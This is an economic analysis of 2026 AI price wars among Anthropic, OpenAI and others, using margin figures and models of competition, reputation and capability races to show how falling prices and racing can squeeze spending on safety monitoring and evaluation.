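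Competition then spread to more capable models. On 10 August Anthropic made Sonnet 5's introductory price permanent, and eleven days later OpenAI discounted Sol for three months. Anthropic left the headline price of its flagship unchanged on 1 September but cut the cached price by three-quarters, which lowers the cost of the coding mix by 38 per cent. (Woolf, who assumes that cached input makes up nearly the whole bill, puts the saving at 70 to 75 per cent.)

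OpenAI and Anthropic launched rival models on 22 September. OpenAI halved the discounted price of Sol, while Anthropic charged a fifth less for Opus 5.5 than for Opus 5 and cut the cached price by 60 per cent. A week later, OpenAI replaced the disappointing GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol and halved the cached price as well. Woolf found GPT-6.1 Sol comparable to OpenAI's flagship, Astra, which had come out 26 days earlier and cost five times as much per new token.

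Anthropic's list prices then held steady for a while. *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment researcher Sacra with information from November, still lists Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20 and Fable 5.1 at $10 and $50. Anthropic had also released a newer Sonnet at Sonnet 5's price.

### Lower costs and the fight for customers

A company may cut its price because the model costs less to run, or because it wants to take customers from a rival and will accept a lower profit margin. Only the second kind of cut leaves less money for safety work.

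Opus 5.5 is the clearest case of lower costs, since Anthropic said it takes less computing to run. Lower costs are a less likely explanation for the Luna cut, because OpenAI reduced the price by 80% after selling the model for only five weeks. Engineers can make a model cheaper to run after launch, but a fivefold saving in that time would be remarkable, so OpenAI probably either gave up a large margin or accepted a very small one. The three-month discount on Sol also looks like an attempt to win customers, since running costs don't go back up on a set date.

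The two motives often work together. Lower costs made the Opus 5.5 price cut affordable, and competition gave Anthropic a reason to make it. Without rivals, the company could have kept the whole saving as profit.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate these effects across the market. They looked only at open models, reasoning that competition keeps their prices close to cost, and then removed the part of the price decline due to cheaper hardware. They attribute the remainder to better algorithms. The method works only if margins on open models stay fairly constant. If hosts of those models started to sell at a loss, the researchers would wrongly attribute the resulting price drop to technical progress.

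Some analysts think that some companies already sell tokens below cost. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026), a proposal for trading contracts on token prices, argues that companies with spare capacity sell below marginal cost to gain market share. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) also says that the lowest prices don't cover the cost of serving tokens, and that private lenders cover the gap. Outsiders can't easily check these claims because sellers rarely publish their cost of serving a token. Du, by contrast, argues that OpenAI's price for its reasoning model o1 reflected market power and not cost, taking as proof that in early 2025 OpenAI charged $15 for o1 while DeepSeek charged 55 cents for its own reasoning model, R1. That follows only if R1 was about as expensive to run as o1 and DeepSeek was not losing money on it.

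Price reductions in new model versions and contractual discounts together lowered Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to the company's amended prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, to $17.0 billion. The $600 million reflects little of the September price war, because Opus 5.5 was on sale for only the last nine days of the quarter.

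### What each margin measures

Reports on the profits of AI companies use several ratios, and the same company can look very profitable on one and ruinous on another.

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting the direct cost of supplying the product. For an AI company, that direct cost is mainly the computing needed to answer customers, and it excludes training, research and most salaries. Companies can differ on whether to include the cost of serving free users. Compute margin is narrower and subtracts only the cost of running models for paying users.

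Anthropic's prospectus gives a third ratio, "compute efficiency", which is revenue divided by all the company's spending on computing and infrastructure (Tully 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*), including training (Lorica 2026, *Anthropic's IPO*). According to Lorica, the company took in about 40 cents for each dollar of this spending in early 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Sacra puts the third-quarter figure at $1.72.

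This ratio sets a lower limit on Anthropic's compute margin, the share of revenue left after paying for the computing used to serve customers. If all of Anthropic's computing had gone to paying customers, a ratio of r would give a margin of 1 − 1/r, or 52 per cent in the second quarter and 42 per cent in the third. The real margin must be higher, because some of the computing went to training.

Before Anthropic published its accounts, PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimated the company's second-quarter gross margin at about 44 per cent. The same reasoning casts doubt on this estimate. All computing took only 48 per cent of revenue, so the estimate could be right only if other direct costs, such as customer support, took at least another 8 per cent.

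Operating margin counts nearly all the costs of running the business, including training and salaries. Anthropic also publishes an adjusted version that excludes stock-based pay and non-cash donations.

### The margins of OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2024 Anthropic's gross margin was minus 94 per cent, meaning it spent $1.94 to supply each dollar's worth of service, while OpenAI's was 40 per cent. The Information reported that OpenAI's margin fell to 33 per cent in 2025, short of the 46 per cent the company had forecast, because the cost of renting servers had grown faster than revenue. Anthropic expected a margin of 40 per cent for 2025, ten percentage points below an earlier goal.

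OpenAI's gross margin in 2025 was 33%, but it had an operating loss of $1.60 for each dollar of revenue. Gross margin subtracts only the direct cost of providing the service, while the operating loss also includes research, training and other operating costs. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, figures that the writer Ed Zitron had made public and the *Financial Times* had verified.

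| Company and period | Measure | Margin | Main costs it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Gross | 40% | Training, research, most salaries |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Gross | 33% | Training, research, most salaries |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Operating | −160% | Financing |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Gross | −94% | Training, research, most salaries |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Gross (expected) | 40% | Training, research, most salaries |
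| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Compute (probably) | 85% | As above, plus free and internal use |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | Operating | 8% | Financing |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | Adjusted operating | 19% | Financing, pay in shares, donations |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | Operating | −3% | Financing |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | Adjusted operating | 15% | Financing, pay in shares, donations |

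The 85 per cent figure drew attention when Anthropic published its prospectus in October 2026. It appears in the headline of Palazzolo's newsletter for The Information, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. Figures drawn from the prospectus make it likely that this is a compute margin, which excludes the cost of free users, the staff's own use of the models, and all training and research. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), at most 27 per cent of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of the year went to serving paying customers. All computing and infrastructure together took 55 cents of each dollar of revenue in that period, so serving those customers took at most 15 cents, leaving a margin of at least 85 per cent.

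The same calculation gives a sensible result for 2025, when paying customers accounted for at most 38 per cent of computing. Anthropic spent roughly $7.3 billion on computing that year. This total combines Sacra's figure for the first nine months with an estimate for the last quarter based on the ratio in Tully's article. At 38 per cent, paying customers' share would have been about $2.8 billion, leaving 39 per cent of the year's $4.6 billion revenue, which is very close to the gross margin Anthropic had expected.

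Anthropic's cost of serving customers fell from about 61 cents of each dollar of revenue to about 15 cents within a year. Better software and hardware probably explain much of this, but prices may have helped too, since Ramp's index was still rising until February 2026. The first half of the year ended on 30 June, before most of the price cuts, so the 85 per cent margin shows how much room Anthropic had to cut prices when the price war began, not its margin after the cuts.

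Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. The company attributed the change "primarily" to $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice, at much higher rates than under its long contracts, and $2.0 billion of non-cash donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The second quarter remained the only profitable one of the past seven, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

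The adjusted margin, which excludes the donations, fell from 19 to 15 per cent. (An early press figure of 11 per cent, which Mowshowitz repeated before the company filed its results, was too low.) Price cuts could account for a good part of the fall. If customers had bought the same amount at the old prices, the company would have taken in another $600 million, and the margin would have been about 18 per cent. But customers would probably have bought less, and some of the cuts reflected lower running costs, so the true effect was smaller.

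Anthropic's compute margin almost certainly stayed high. If paying customers still accounted for 27 per cent of its computing in the third quarter, the margin was about 84 per cent. Even if their share had risen to 40 per cent, the margin would have been 77 per cent.

### How far the market is commoditized

The AI market of 2026 is closer to a commodity market for cheap models than for expensive ones, judging by how readily buyers switch, how similar prices are for comparable products, and how close prices are to marginal cost.

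Buyers who switch providers are often moving to a better model, not just a cheaper one. Kharazian told Phillips that billions of dollars in business spending can move from one provider to another in a month when a new model comes out. Mowshowitz partly attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to customers' dislike of several recent Opus models and to the quality of OpenAI's Astra. Customers can also leave for other reasons. Sacra cites a report that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

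The switching has not yet reduced Anthropic's overall revenue much. Its existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September 2026 as a year earlier, according to Rijo. That doesn't show that customers are loyal, because in a market growing this fast, a company can lose market share while its sales rise. Some customers are also large enough to bargain, since the top five supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

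Prices for similar models have not fully converged. In September, businesses on Ramp paid an average of 90 cents per million tokens to Anthropic and 48 cents to OpenAI, and Anthropic's price had been nearly double OpenAI's all year. Kharazian told Roytburg that Anthropic "probably has some pricing power" but that its advantage was shrinking as OpenAI's lower prices won it a growing share of tokens. These averages overstate Anthropic's advantage if its customers simply choose larger models. But Anthropic's list prices were also higher. In late September, Opus 5.5 cost twice as much per new token as GPT-6.1 Sol.

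The market also has few large sellers. Du measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the companies' percentage shares, so that a monopoly scores 10,000. The index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, and OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 per cent, but the four largest companies still had 81 per cent of the market. These companies did fight a fierce price war, but when there are few sellers, each can see that a price cut will provoke the others, which gives all of them some reason to hold back.

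Margins are the strongest evidence against full commoditization. Anthropic's compute margin was near 85 per cent, which means its prices were more than six times the cost of the computing that served its paying customers. A monitoring system that added 5 per cent to that cost would take less than one cent of each dollar of revenue, and even Anthropic's first filters, which added 23.7 per cent, would take under four cents. A company that sells an open-weight model at cost has no margin to absorb such an expense. Many hosts can offer the identical model, so they compete mainly on price, speed and reliability.

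High margins and collapsing prices can exist together because everyday use differs from frontier use. Several cheap models are good enough for summaries, simple questions and routine code, and in that market Luna's price fell almost to DeepSeek's. For the hardest work, customers still paid $10 and $50 in September for the best model they could get, but similar or better ability soon sold for less. OpenAI offered ability comparable to Astra's at a fifth of the price within 26 days. Anthropic took three weeks to release Opus 5.5, which Woolf considers better than Fable 5.1, at two-fifths of Fable's price. To keep charging a premium for frontier ability in 2026, a company had to keep releasing better models.

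## How price competition affects safety spending

The price model described earlier comes from an argument that the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand made in 1883. If companies sell identical products and compete only on price, the price falls to marginal cost, which leaves no margin to spend on safety.

Suppose two companies sell the same model's output. Each spends c to serve a million tokens, and customers always buy from the cheaper company, or divide equally if the prices match. If both charge a price p above c, each earns (p − c)Q/2, where Q is the total sold in millions of tokens. A company that lowers its price slightly then sells to everyone and earns almost (p − c)Q, nearly twice as much. Its rival has the same incentive, so no price above c can last. A price below c can't last either, because it loses money on every sale. Both companies therefore charge exactly c, even though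 there are only two of them.

The argument assumes that either company could serve the whole market and that buyers see no difference between the products. The first assumption was often false in 2026. Chips were scarce enough that Anthropic had to rent computing capacity at short notice, and a company without spare chips can't take all of a rival's customers. The argument therefore describes an extreme case, which cheap models came much closer to in 2026 than expensive ones did.

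### A cost for one company and a cost for all

Suppose one of the two companies adds a monitoring filter that raises its cost from 50 cents to 52.5 cents per million tokens. Its rival can charge 52 cents, take every customer and still make a profit. The company with the filter can match that price only by selling at a loss, so it drops the filter or leaves the market.

If both companies add the filter, they still undercut each other, but only down to 52.5 cents. Each earns nothing above its costs, just as it did without the filter, and customers pay the filter's full cost of 2.5 cents. A company may therefore refuse to add a safeguard alone but not object to one that also binds all its rivals.

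Evaluation is harder to pay for because it is a fixed cost. Even if every company has to evaluate its models, each can still gain by undercutting any price above marginal cost, so the price doesn't rise to cover evaluation. Companies lose money until enough of them leave the market or their products differ enough to support a higher price. Training is also a fixed cost, and a far larger one. A company that develops its own models can't survive for long if it charges only marginal cost, but a host that runs somebody else's open-weight model can, because it pays for neither training nor evaluation.

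Growing sales make it easier to pay for safety evaluations when prices fall. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that weekly volume on OpenRouter rose from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026. A company whose sales grew that fast could pay the same evaluation bill by setting aside about 1/68 as much revenue per token.

Most real markets fall between identical products and unrelated ones. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses a standard formula for such markets, in which companies decide how much to produce and the price adjusts until everything sells:

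qᵢ = [2 − γ − (2 + γ(N − 2))cᵢ + γΣcⱼ] / [(2 − γ)(2 + γ(N − 1))]

Here qᵢ is one company's sales, cᵢ is its unit cost, Σcⱼ is the sum of its rivals' unit costs, and N is the number of companies. The similarity of their products, γ, runs from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. Tsoy applies the formula to businesses that use AI, but it works for any sellers. The table assumes five companies whose unit cost starts at half the highest price anyone would pay and then rises by 5 per cent.

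| Similarity of products (γ) | Sales a company loses if it alone bears the cost | Sales each company loses if all bear it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 21% | 5% |

When every company bears the cost, sales fall by 5 per cent however similar the products are, because all of them become more expensive and some buyers buy less. Similarity matters only when one company bears the cost alone. Even if the products are nearly identical, that company loses about a fifth of its sales rather than all of them, because its rivals have already decided how much to produce. This assumption about rivals' output is closer to a market in which chips are scarce.

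### The invented company in a price war

The invented company from the discussion of safety costs sells tokens at $1 per million and spends 50 cents to serve them. Monitoring costs it another 2.5 cents and evaluation two-thirds of a cent. Suppose a price war pushes its price down to 55 cents while its costs and sales stay the same. Its margin before safety costs falls from 50 cents to 5 cents, and monitoring takes half of that margin instead of 5 per cent.

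Before the price war, the company had $1.5 billion left in a quarter after paying the cost of serving its customers, and it spent $95 million of that on safety work. After the price war, it has $150 million left and still spends $95 million on safety work, which leaves $55 million for training, research and salaries.

Dropping the filter saves $75 million a quarter at either price, but the company risks less by dropping it when its margin is thinner. Suppose some customers would leave if they learned the filter was gone. At $1, each million tokens of lost sales costs the company 50 cents of margin, so dropping the filter pays only if fewer than 5 per cent of sales disappear. At 55 cents, the margin is only 5 cents, so dropping the filter pays unless at least half of sales disappear. A company that is short of cash has a further reason to cut, because it may not last long enough to benefit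 from a good reputation.

The company could instead keep the filter and raise its price by 2.5 cents. How many sales it would then lose depends on how readily its customers switch. Economists measure this by the elasticity of demand, ε, the percentage of sales a company loses when it raises its price by 1 per cent. Ellison (2022), in *Monopoly*, a set of lecture slides, derives the margin of a company that sets its price to maximise profit:

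(p − c)/p = 1/ε

The left-hand side is close to what accountants call gross margin (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture transcript). The formula also works for a company with rivals if ε is the elasticity of demand for its own product when the rivals' prices stay the same. A high margin then means that relatively few customers would leave if the company raised its price.

| Price per million tokens | Margin before safety costs | Monitoring as a share of that margin | Elasticity (ε) | Sales lost if the price rises by 2.5 cents |
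|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 50 cents | 5% | 2 | about 5% |
| $0.75 | 25 cents | 10% | 3 | about 10% |
| $0.55 | 5 cents | 50% | 11 | about 50% |

The last column is approximate because the formula is exact only for very small changes. It is also misleading when a company prices below its most profitable level to win market share, as some AI companies may have done in 2026. Still, the table shows why a price war could threaten monitoring at one company and barely affect it at another. Anthropic, with a compute margin of about 85 per cent, was better placed than the company in the first row, while a host that sells an open-weight model near cost is in the position shown in the last row.

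### The customers who are about to leave

So far the filter has been only a cost, but some buyers may be willing to pay for it. In 1975 the economist Michael Spence studied a monopoly that chooses both the price and the quality of its product, and identified a reason why it may choose badly even when buyers can see the quality perfectly.

Suppose the filter costs 2.5 cents per million tokens. Customers value it at 6 cents on average, but those closest to leaving value it at only 1 cent. If the company adds the filter and raises its price by 2.5 cents, those customers leave. If it raises the price by only 1 cent, they stay, but the company earns 1.5 cents less on every million tokens it sells. The company may therefore decide against a filter that is worth more to its customers than it costs.

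In Ellison's version, a monopoly raises quality until one more unit of it costs as much as it is worth to the marginal buyer, who is only just willing to buy. The best level for everyone served depends on what quality is worth to the average buyer. The company can't learn this from its sales, because a committed customer buys at the current price whether the filter is worth 3 cents to her or 30. Quality is too low when the marginal buyer values it less than the average buyer does, and too high when she values it more. The lecture notes *201 Notes* call either error the "Spence distortion".

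Spence wrote about monopoly, but a company with rivals also has to watch the customers who are about to leave. In a price war, many of these customers probably care mostly about price. If the company sets its safeguards to please them, the safeguards will be weaker than its other customers would like.

A developer could offer two versions of a model, with a stricter, more expensive one for customers such as hospitals. That would work well for safeguards that protect the buyer. It would fail for a filter that blocks instructions for making a weapon, because anyone who wanted the instructions would buy the cheaper version without the filter.

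### Why a good reputation needs a profit

Spence assumes that buyers know the quality of what they buy. But buyers of AI models usually can't see whether a company runs the filter it has promised, so they must rely on its reputation. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when the fear of losing customers is enough to keep a seller honest.

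In their model, no court enforces the seller's promises, but buyers share everything they learn at no cost, so a seller who cheats one customer loses all of them. Even so, if the price only just covers the cost of high quality, every seller cheats, because cheating brings a one-time profit and the future sales it forfeits would have earned nothing. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for more than the lowest quality, so high quality is unavailable even if many buyers would gladly pay what it costs to produce.

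A seller has reason to stay honest only if its price is far enough above cost that the profit from all its future sales is worth more than the gain from cheating once. Klein and Leffler argue that competition for this margin leads sellers to spend it on things they can't resell, such as brand advertising, rather than attracting new sellers until the margin vanishes. A seller that cheated would lose that investment. Rasmusen (2001) describes how buyers who don't know a seller's costs can take conspicuous spending of this kind as a sign that its price is high enough to keep it honest. AI buyers usually don't know their sellers' costs.

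Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, worked out how large the margin has to be. For the missing filter, his result can be written as

p − c ≥ (r/h) × s

Here c is the cost of serving a million tokens with the filter, s is what the company saves by secretly leaving it out, r is the yearly interest rate, and h is the chance in any year that buyers find out. Competition from new companies keeps the margin from rising above this level. A newcomer has to sell good quality at a loss until buyers trust it, and the later margin only repays that loss.

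The hypothetical company saves 2.5 cents per million tokens by leaving out the filter. If the interest rate is 10 per cent and the chance of being caught each year is 50 per cent, it needs a margin of half a cent per million tokens to stay honest. If the chance of being caught is 5 per cent, it needs a margin of 5 cents.

At a price of $1, the company has 47.5 cents left after serving and monitoring, so a yearly chance of about 0.5 per cent of being discovered is enough to keep it honest. At 55 cents, it has 2.5 cents left, and the chance must be at least 10 per cent. By this estimate, the price war makes reputation a much weaker protection for the filter, even though the filter costs the same and nobody has become less careful.

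### Safety that buyers never observe

The necessary margin grows without limit as the chance of discovery approaches zero. Shapiro mentions safety features as an example of what buyers may be unable to judge even after buying the product. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, named such products "credence goods". *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* (2001) gives the example of brake shoes that a garage replaces too early. The new ones work just as well as if the old ones had been worn out, so the driver never learns that the repair was unnecessary.

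Customers have trouble judging much of the safety work on AI models. They soon notice when a model writes code that doesn't run, but customers who never ask about nerve agents don't see whether the filter for such questions works, and a monitor for rogue AI agents makes no visible difference until an agent goes wrong. Evaluation before release is even harder to judge, because a thoroughly tested model and an untested one can behave identically for months.

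Business buyers have more ways to protect themselves. Taylor and Wiggins (1997) compared two systems that manufacturers use to buy parts. Under the system they call American, the buyer takes competitive bids from many suppliers, places large orders and inspects each delivery, so suppliers keep quality up to avoid having a delivery rejected. Under the Japanese system, the buyer keeps a few long-term suppliers, places small orders and doesn't inspect, and suppliers keep quality up to avoid losing a valuable relationship. A business that sends each request to whichever model is cheapest, and doesn't test the answers, has neither protection. It might be able to test for accuracy, but it would struggle to test a safety filter that it is not supposed to trigger.

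### Harm to the buyer and harm to others

Now suppose that buyers know everything about the filter, and that it prevents 2 cents of expected harm to them and 8 cents of harm to other people for every million tokens. They will pay at most 2 cents for it, but it costs 2.5 cents. No company can sell it at a profit, even though it prevents four times as much harm as it costs.

Better information, a good reputation and loyal customers can't solve this problem, because they all depend on what the buyer is willing to pay. High margins don't solve it either, but they let managers choose to pay for the filter, and price competition removes that choice.

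Some harm to outsiders also hurts the buyer. If a bank's AI assistant gives a customer ruinous advice, the bank may face a lawsuit and bad publicity, so it will pay for a model that is less likely to give such advice. How much of this pressure reaches the model's developer depends on its deal with the bank.

### Tsoy's model of businesses that buy AI

Tsoy studies a market with one AI provider and several competing businesses. In his example, travel agencies use a chatbot that may give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies bear the full cost of such accidents, but the provider can charge more for a safer model.

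The provider first decides how much to invest in safety, for example by collecting data and training the model on it. Each business then bargains with the provider over the fee, and afterwards decides how much safety training to add for its own use. Finally, the businesses compete for customers, and their sales follow the formula given earlier.

A business's cost per unit is

c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

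where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model and b is the extra cost per unit from accidents when safety investment is at its starting level. The business's own investment is k and the provider's is n. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, reflects the fact that the provider's general data suit any one business less well than its own data would, and β measures how fast accidents decline with more training.

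Competition gives each business a strong reason to invest in safety. A business with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, so it gains much more than the businesses do as a group. With five businesses and a similarity of 0.9, a business gains 4.3 times as much from lowering its own costs as the whole industry does. If β is 1, the businesses aim for about twice the level of safety that would maximise their joint profit.

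More competition can also reduce safety, because each business earns less and so has less to gain from preventing accidents. If the number of businesses rises from two to five, with the other values unchanged, the level of safety they aim for falls by about a fifth. Making their products more similar also lowers it at first, then raises it slightly once the products are nearly identical.

The provider has a weaker incentive to invest, because it pays for its investment before the bargaining starts and then gets only part of the benefit. If the two sides have equal bargaining power and the fee is a fixed subscription, the provider receives half of what its investment is worth to the businesses. With a per-token fee and the same five businesses, it receives about a third. A per-token fee makes each extra sale more expensive for a business, which puts it at a disadvantage against its rivals,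 so it agrees to pay less. AI companies sell much of their service to businesses by the token.

The provider's low investment doesn't always make the final product less safe. As long as the businesses are also investing, they make up for whatever the provider leaves out, although they may pay more for the same result. The product can end up less safe when the provider does all the safety work, which may happen when it has many customers. Even then, the provider doesn't necessarily invest less than would maximize joint profit, because competition makes the businesses willing to pay more for safety than joint profit would justify.

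Two features of the model limit how far it applies to price wars between AI companies. Its main version has only one provider, so the competition is among the businesses that buy from it. Tsoy also explicitly excludes catastrophic risk. He studies smaller, frequent errors that more training data can reduce and whose cost falls on those businesses. A travel agency can add its own training to stop bad legal advice, but it has neither the means nor much reason to run a biological weapons test that the provider skipped.

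### Whether business buyers make price competition safer

The best argument that price competition helps safety is based on the cost of mistakes. Suppose a task takes a million tokens and a failure costs the business $500. One company charges 60 cents for the task, and its model fails once in 1,000 tasks, which adds 50 cents of expected losses. A rival charges 55 cents, but its model fails twice in 1,000 tasks, which adds a dollar. Including these losses, the first model costs $1.10 per task and the second costs $1.55. As tokens get cheaper, mistakes make up a growing share of the total cost, so a sensible buyer should care more about reliability and less about price.

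*Competition with Imperfectly Observed Offers* (Wolitzky, 2026) gives this argument some theoretical support. In its model, the price is fixed, and buyers get only a noisy impression of each seller's quality, as they might from a short trial, then choose the seller that makes the best impression. With more sellers, one that cuts quality is less likely to be chosen. If the impressions are informative enough, more competition therefore raises quality, or at least lets buyers trust sellers more readily.

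That result assumes that quality adds a cost to each sale, as monitoring does. When quality is a fixed cost, as evaluation is, having more sellers leaves each with fewer sales to cover it, and Wolitzky notes that quality falls towards zero as the number of sellers grows. He also holds the price fixed, so his sellers can compete only on quality, whereas sellers in a price war can also charge less.

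Buyers would also have to notice the difference in reliability. A business would need to test each model on about 12,000 tasks to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from 2 in 1,000 with reasonable confidence. The tokens would cost only about $7,000 per model, but someone would have to check the answers. A large bank might do this, but a small firm probably wouldn't. At the pace of releases in September 2026, a new model could also come out before the test was over.

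Many customers moved to better models in 2026, not just to cheaper ones, which supports part of the case. But they switched for better performance. Where safeguards did affect a choice, they counted against the seller. Joseph Perla's users, for example, wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of its interventions. This evidence is thin, but it fits the theory, since a customer with harmless questions notices a filter mainly when it refuses one of them.

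Price competition is therefore likely to reduce monitoring that protects other people more than monitoring that protects the customer. A monitor that stops an agent from deleting its customer's files is worth paying for, and it may also stop some attacks on other people's computers. A filter that blocks weapons instructions does little for the customer who pays for it. A company with no margin to spare will probably keep that filter only if the law requires it or if its managers fear what would happen to the company after a disaster.

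## How a capability race affects safety spending

The theory of capability races began with patents. A company that invents something first can patent it and shut its rivals out, so the second inventor may earn nothing. The economist Glenn Loury published one of the first models of such a race in 1979. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each company in these early models chooses once how much to invest, and that choice sets how fast its research is likely to go.

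Extra speed helps a company in two ways. The prize comes sooner, and the company is more likely to be the one that gets it. Only the first is a gain for the companies as a group, because the second merely takes the prize from a rival. In a standard version of the model,

(company's gain from extra speed) / (group's gain from extra speed) = (r + a)/r

where r is the yearly interest rate and a is the yearly rate at which rivals would make the discovery. With an interest rate of 10 per cent and one rival that would need two years on average (a = 0.5), a company gains six times as much from extra speed as the two companies gain together. Each therefore spends more on speed than they would jointly choose.

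A patent race can benefit everyone else, who get the invention earlier, and its only harm is that companies waste money. But a race can also reduce safety if companies can move faster by giving it up.

### Adding the risk of a disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents the first well-known model of how a capability race affects safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

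A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. A company that cares only about profit and would go bankrupt if it lost has an enmity of 1, even if it doesn't hate its rivals.

The model's last parameter, μ, measures how much natural ability matters. Capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ, so when μ is large, skimping on safety rarely changes who wins.

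Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety slightly, by ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each such win is worth se more to it than losing. The cost is a greater risk of disaster, but only if the team wins, which happens once in n races among n teams. The gain and the cost balance when

s = μ/(en)

up to a maximum of 1. Adding teams lowers safety because each team is less likely to win and so less likely to be responsible for the disaster, while the gain from cutting a corner stays the same.

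The table applies the model's formulas to teams with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2.

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster with two teams | Risk of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams make disaster more likely in every case except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

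### What rivals know about each other

The table also shows that knowledge can make the race more dangerous. When every team knows every capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead, Δ. To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would then be its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). These are equal when

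s = Δ/e

so the leader can be this safe, and no safer, without tempting the second team to overtake it. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's AI causes a disaster 70 per cent of the time. Two teams that discover they are level take no precautions at all.

This result depends on two strong assumptions, that the smallest advantage in the score guarantees victory and that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery, Park and Trager (2022) set out to relax both in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In their model, luck plays a part, so a better score only improves the odds of winning. Rivals who learn that they are close then cut corners, while rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less. The first effect is larger only when small advantages are nearly decisive. Emery, Park and Trager found that when luck matters more, it is often safer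 for rivals to know each other's capabilities.

In the model, the race becomes more dangerous when the losers' safety matters as well as the winner's. Losers tend to be weaker teams, which take fewer precautions, and every team is tempted to rely on the others' precautions. This is closer to the AI industry than the original assumption that only the winner's safety matters, since the company in second place also sells its model to millions of people.

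### How the number of companies matters

In Armstrong's model, a team gives up safety directly for a better score. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. They are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Spending on speed raises a company's chance of being first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI.

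If the same total resources, such as money and chips, are divided among more companies, each company devotes a larger share to speed, so development gets faster and the risk of catastrophe rises.

The model also has a critical market size, above which AGI becomes so dangerous that a company's expected value from building it turns from positive to negative. Companies race anyway. In an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe hurts a company whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

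In a hypothetical example, the first company to build AGI earns $100 billion if there is no catastrophe, while a catastrophe costs every company $50 billion, including those that stayed out. If one company builds AGI alone, the risk of catastrophe is 60 per cent. If two companies race, the risk rises to 70 per cent because both spend less on safety.

| What the two companies do | Expected result for a company that builds | Expected result for a company that stays out |
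|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | – | 0 |
| One builds | +$10 billion | −$30 billion |
| Both race, with equal chances | −$20 billion | – |

A company is better off building whatever its rival does. If the rival stays out, building raises the company's expected return from nothing to $10 billion. If the rival builds, joining reduces its expected loss from $30 billion to $20 billion. Both therefore race, although both would prefer that neither did. When both race, even the winner has an expected loss, because a 70 per cent chance of losing $50 billion outweighs a 30 per cent chance of gaining $100 billion.

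The argument holds only if a catastrophe would also harm companies outside the race. If an accident would ruin only the company that caused it, a company could protect itself by staying out.

More resources per company always bring AGI sooner, but they lower the risk of catastrophe in a market below the critical size and raise it in a market above that size. A company with a good chance of winning a valuable prize has something to protect, so it spends part of any new money on safety.

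An earlier paper by one of the same economists, Polborn (2025), complicates the claim that more companies mean more danger. In its model, the danger arises once there is a second competitor, and further competitors make everyone less reckless. The most reckless competitor alone determines how much risk the others can be drawn into taking. Economic theory is therefore clearer about the effect of adding a second company to a race than about the effect of adding more.

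### Separating the prize from the shared danger

A company in a race has two reasons to go too fast. It wants to take the prize from its rivals, and it ignores most of the danger its speed creates for them. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure the two separately.

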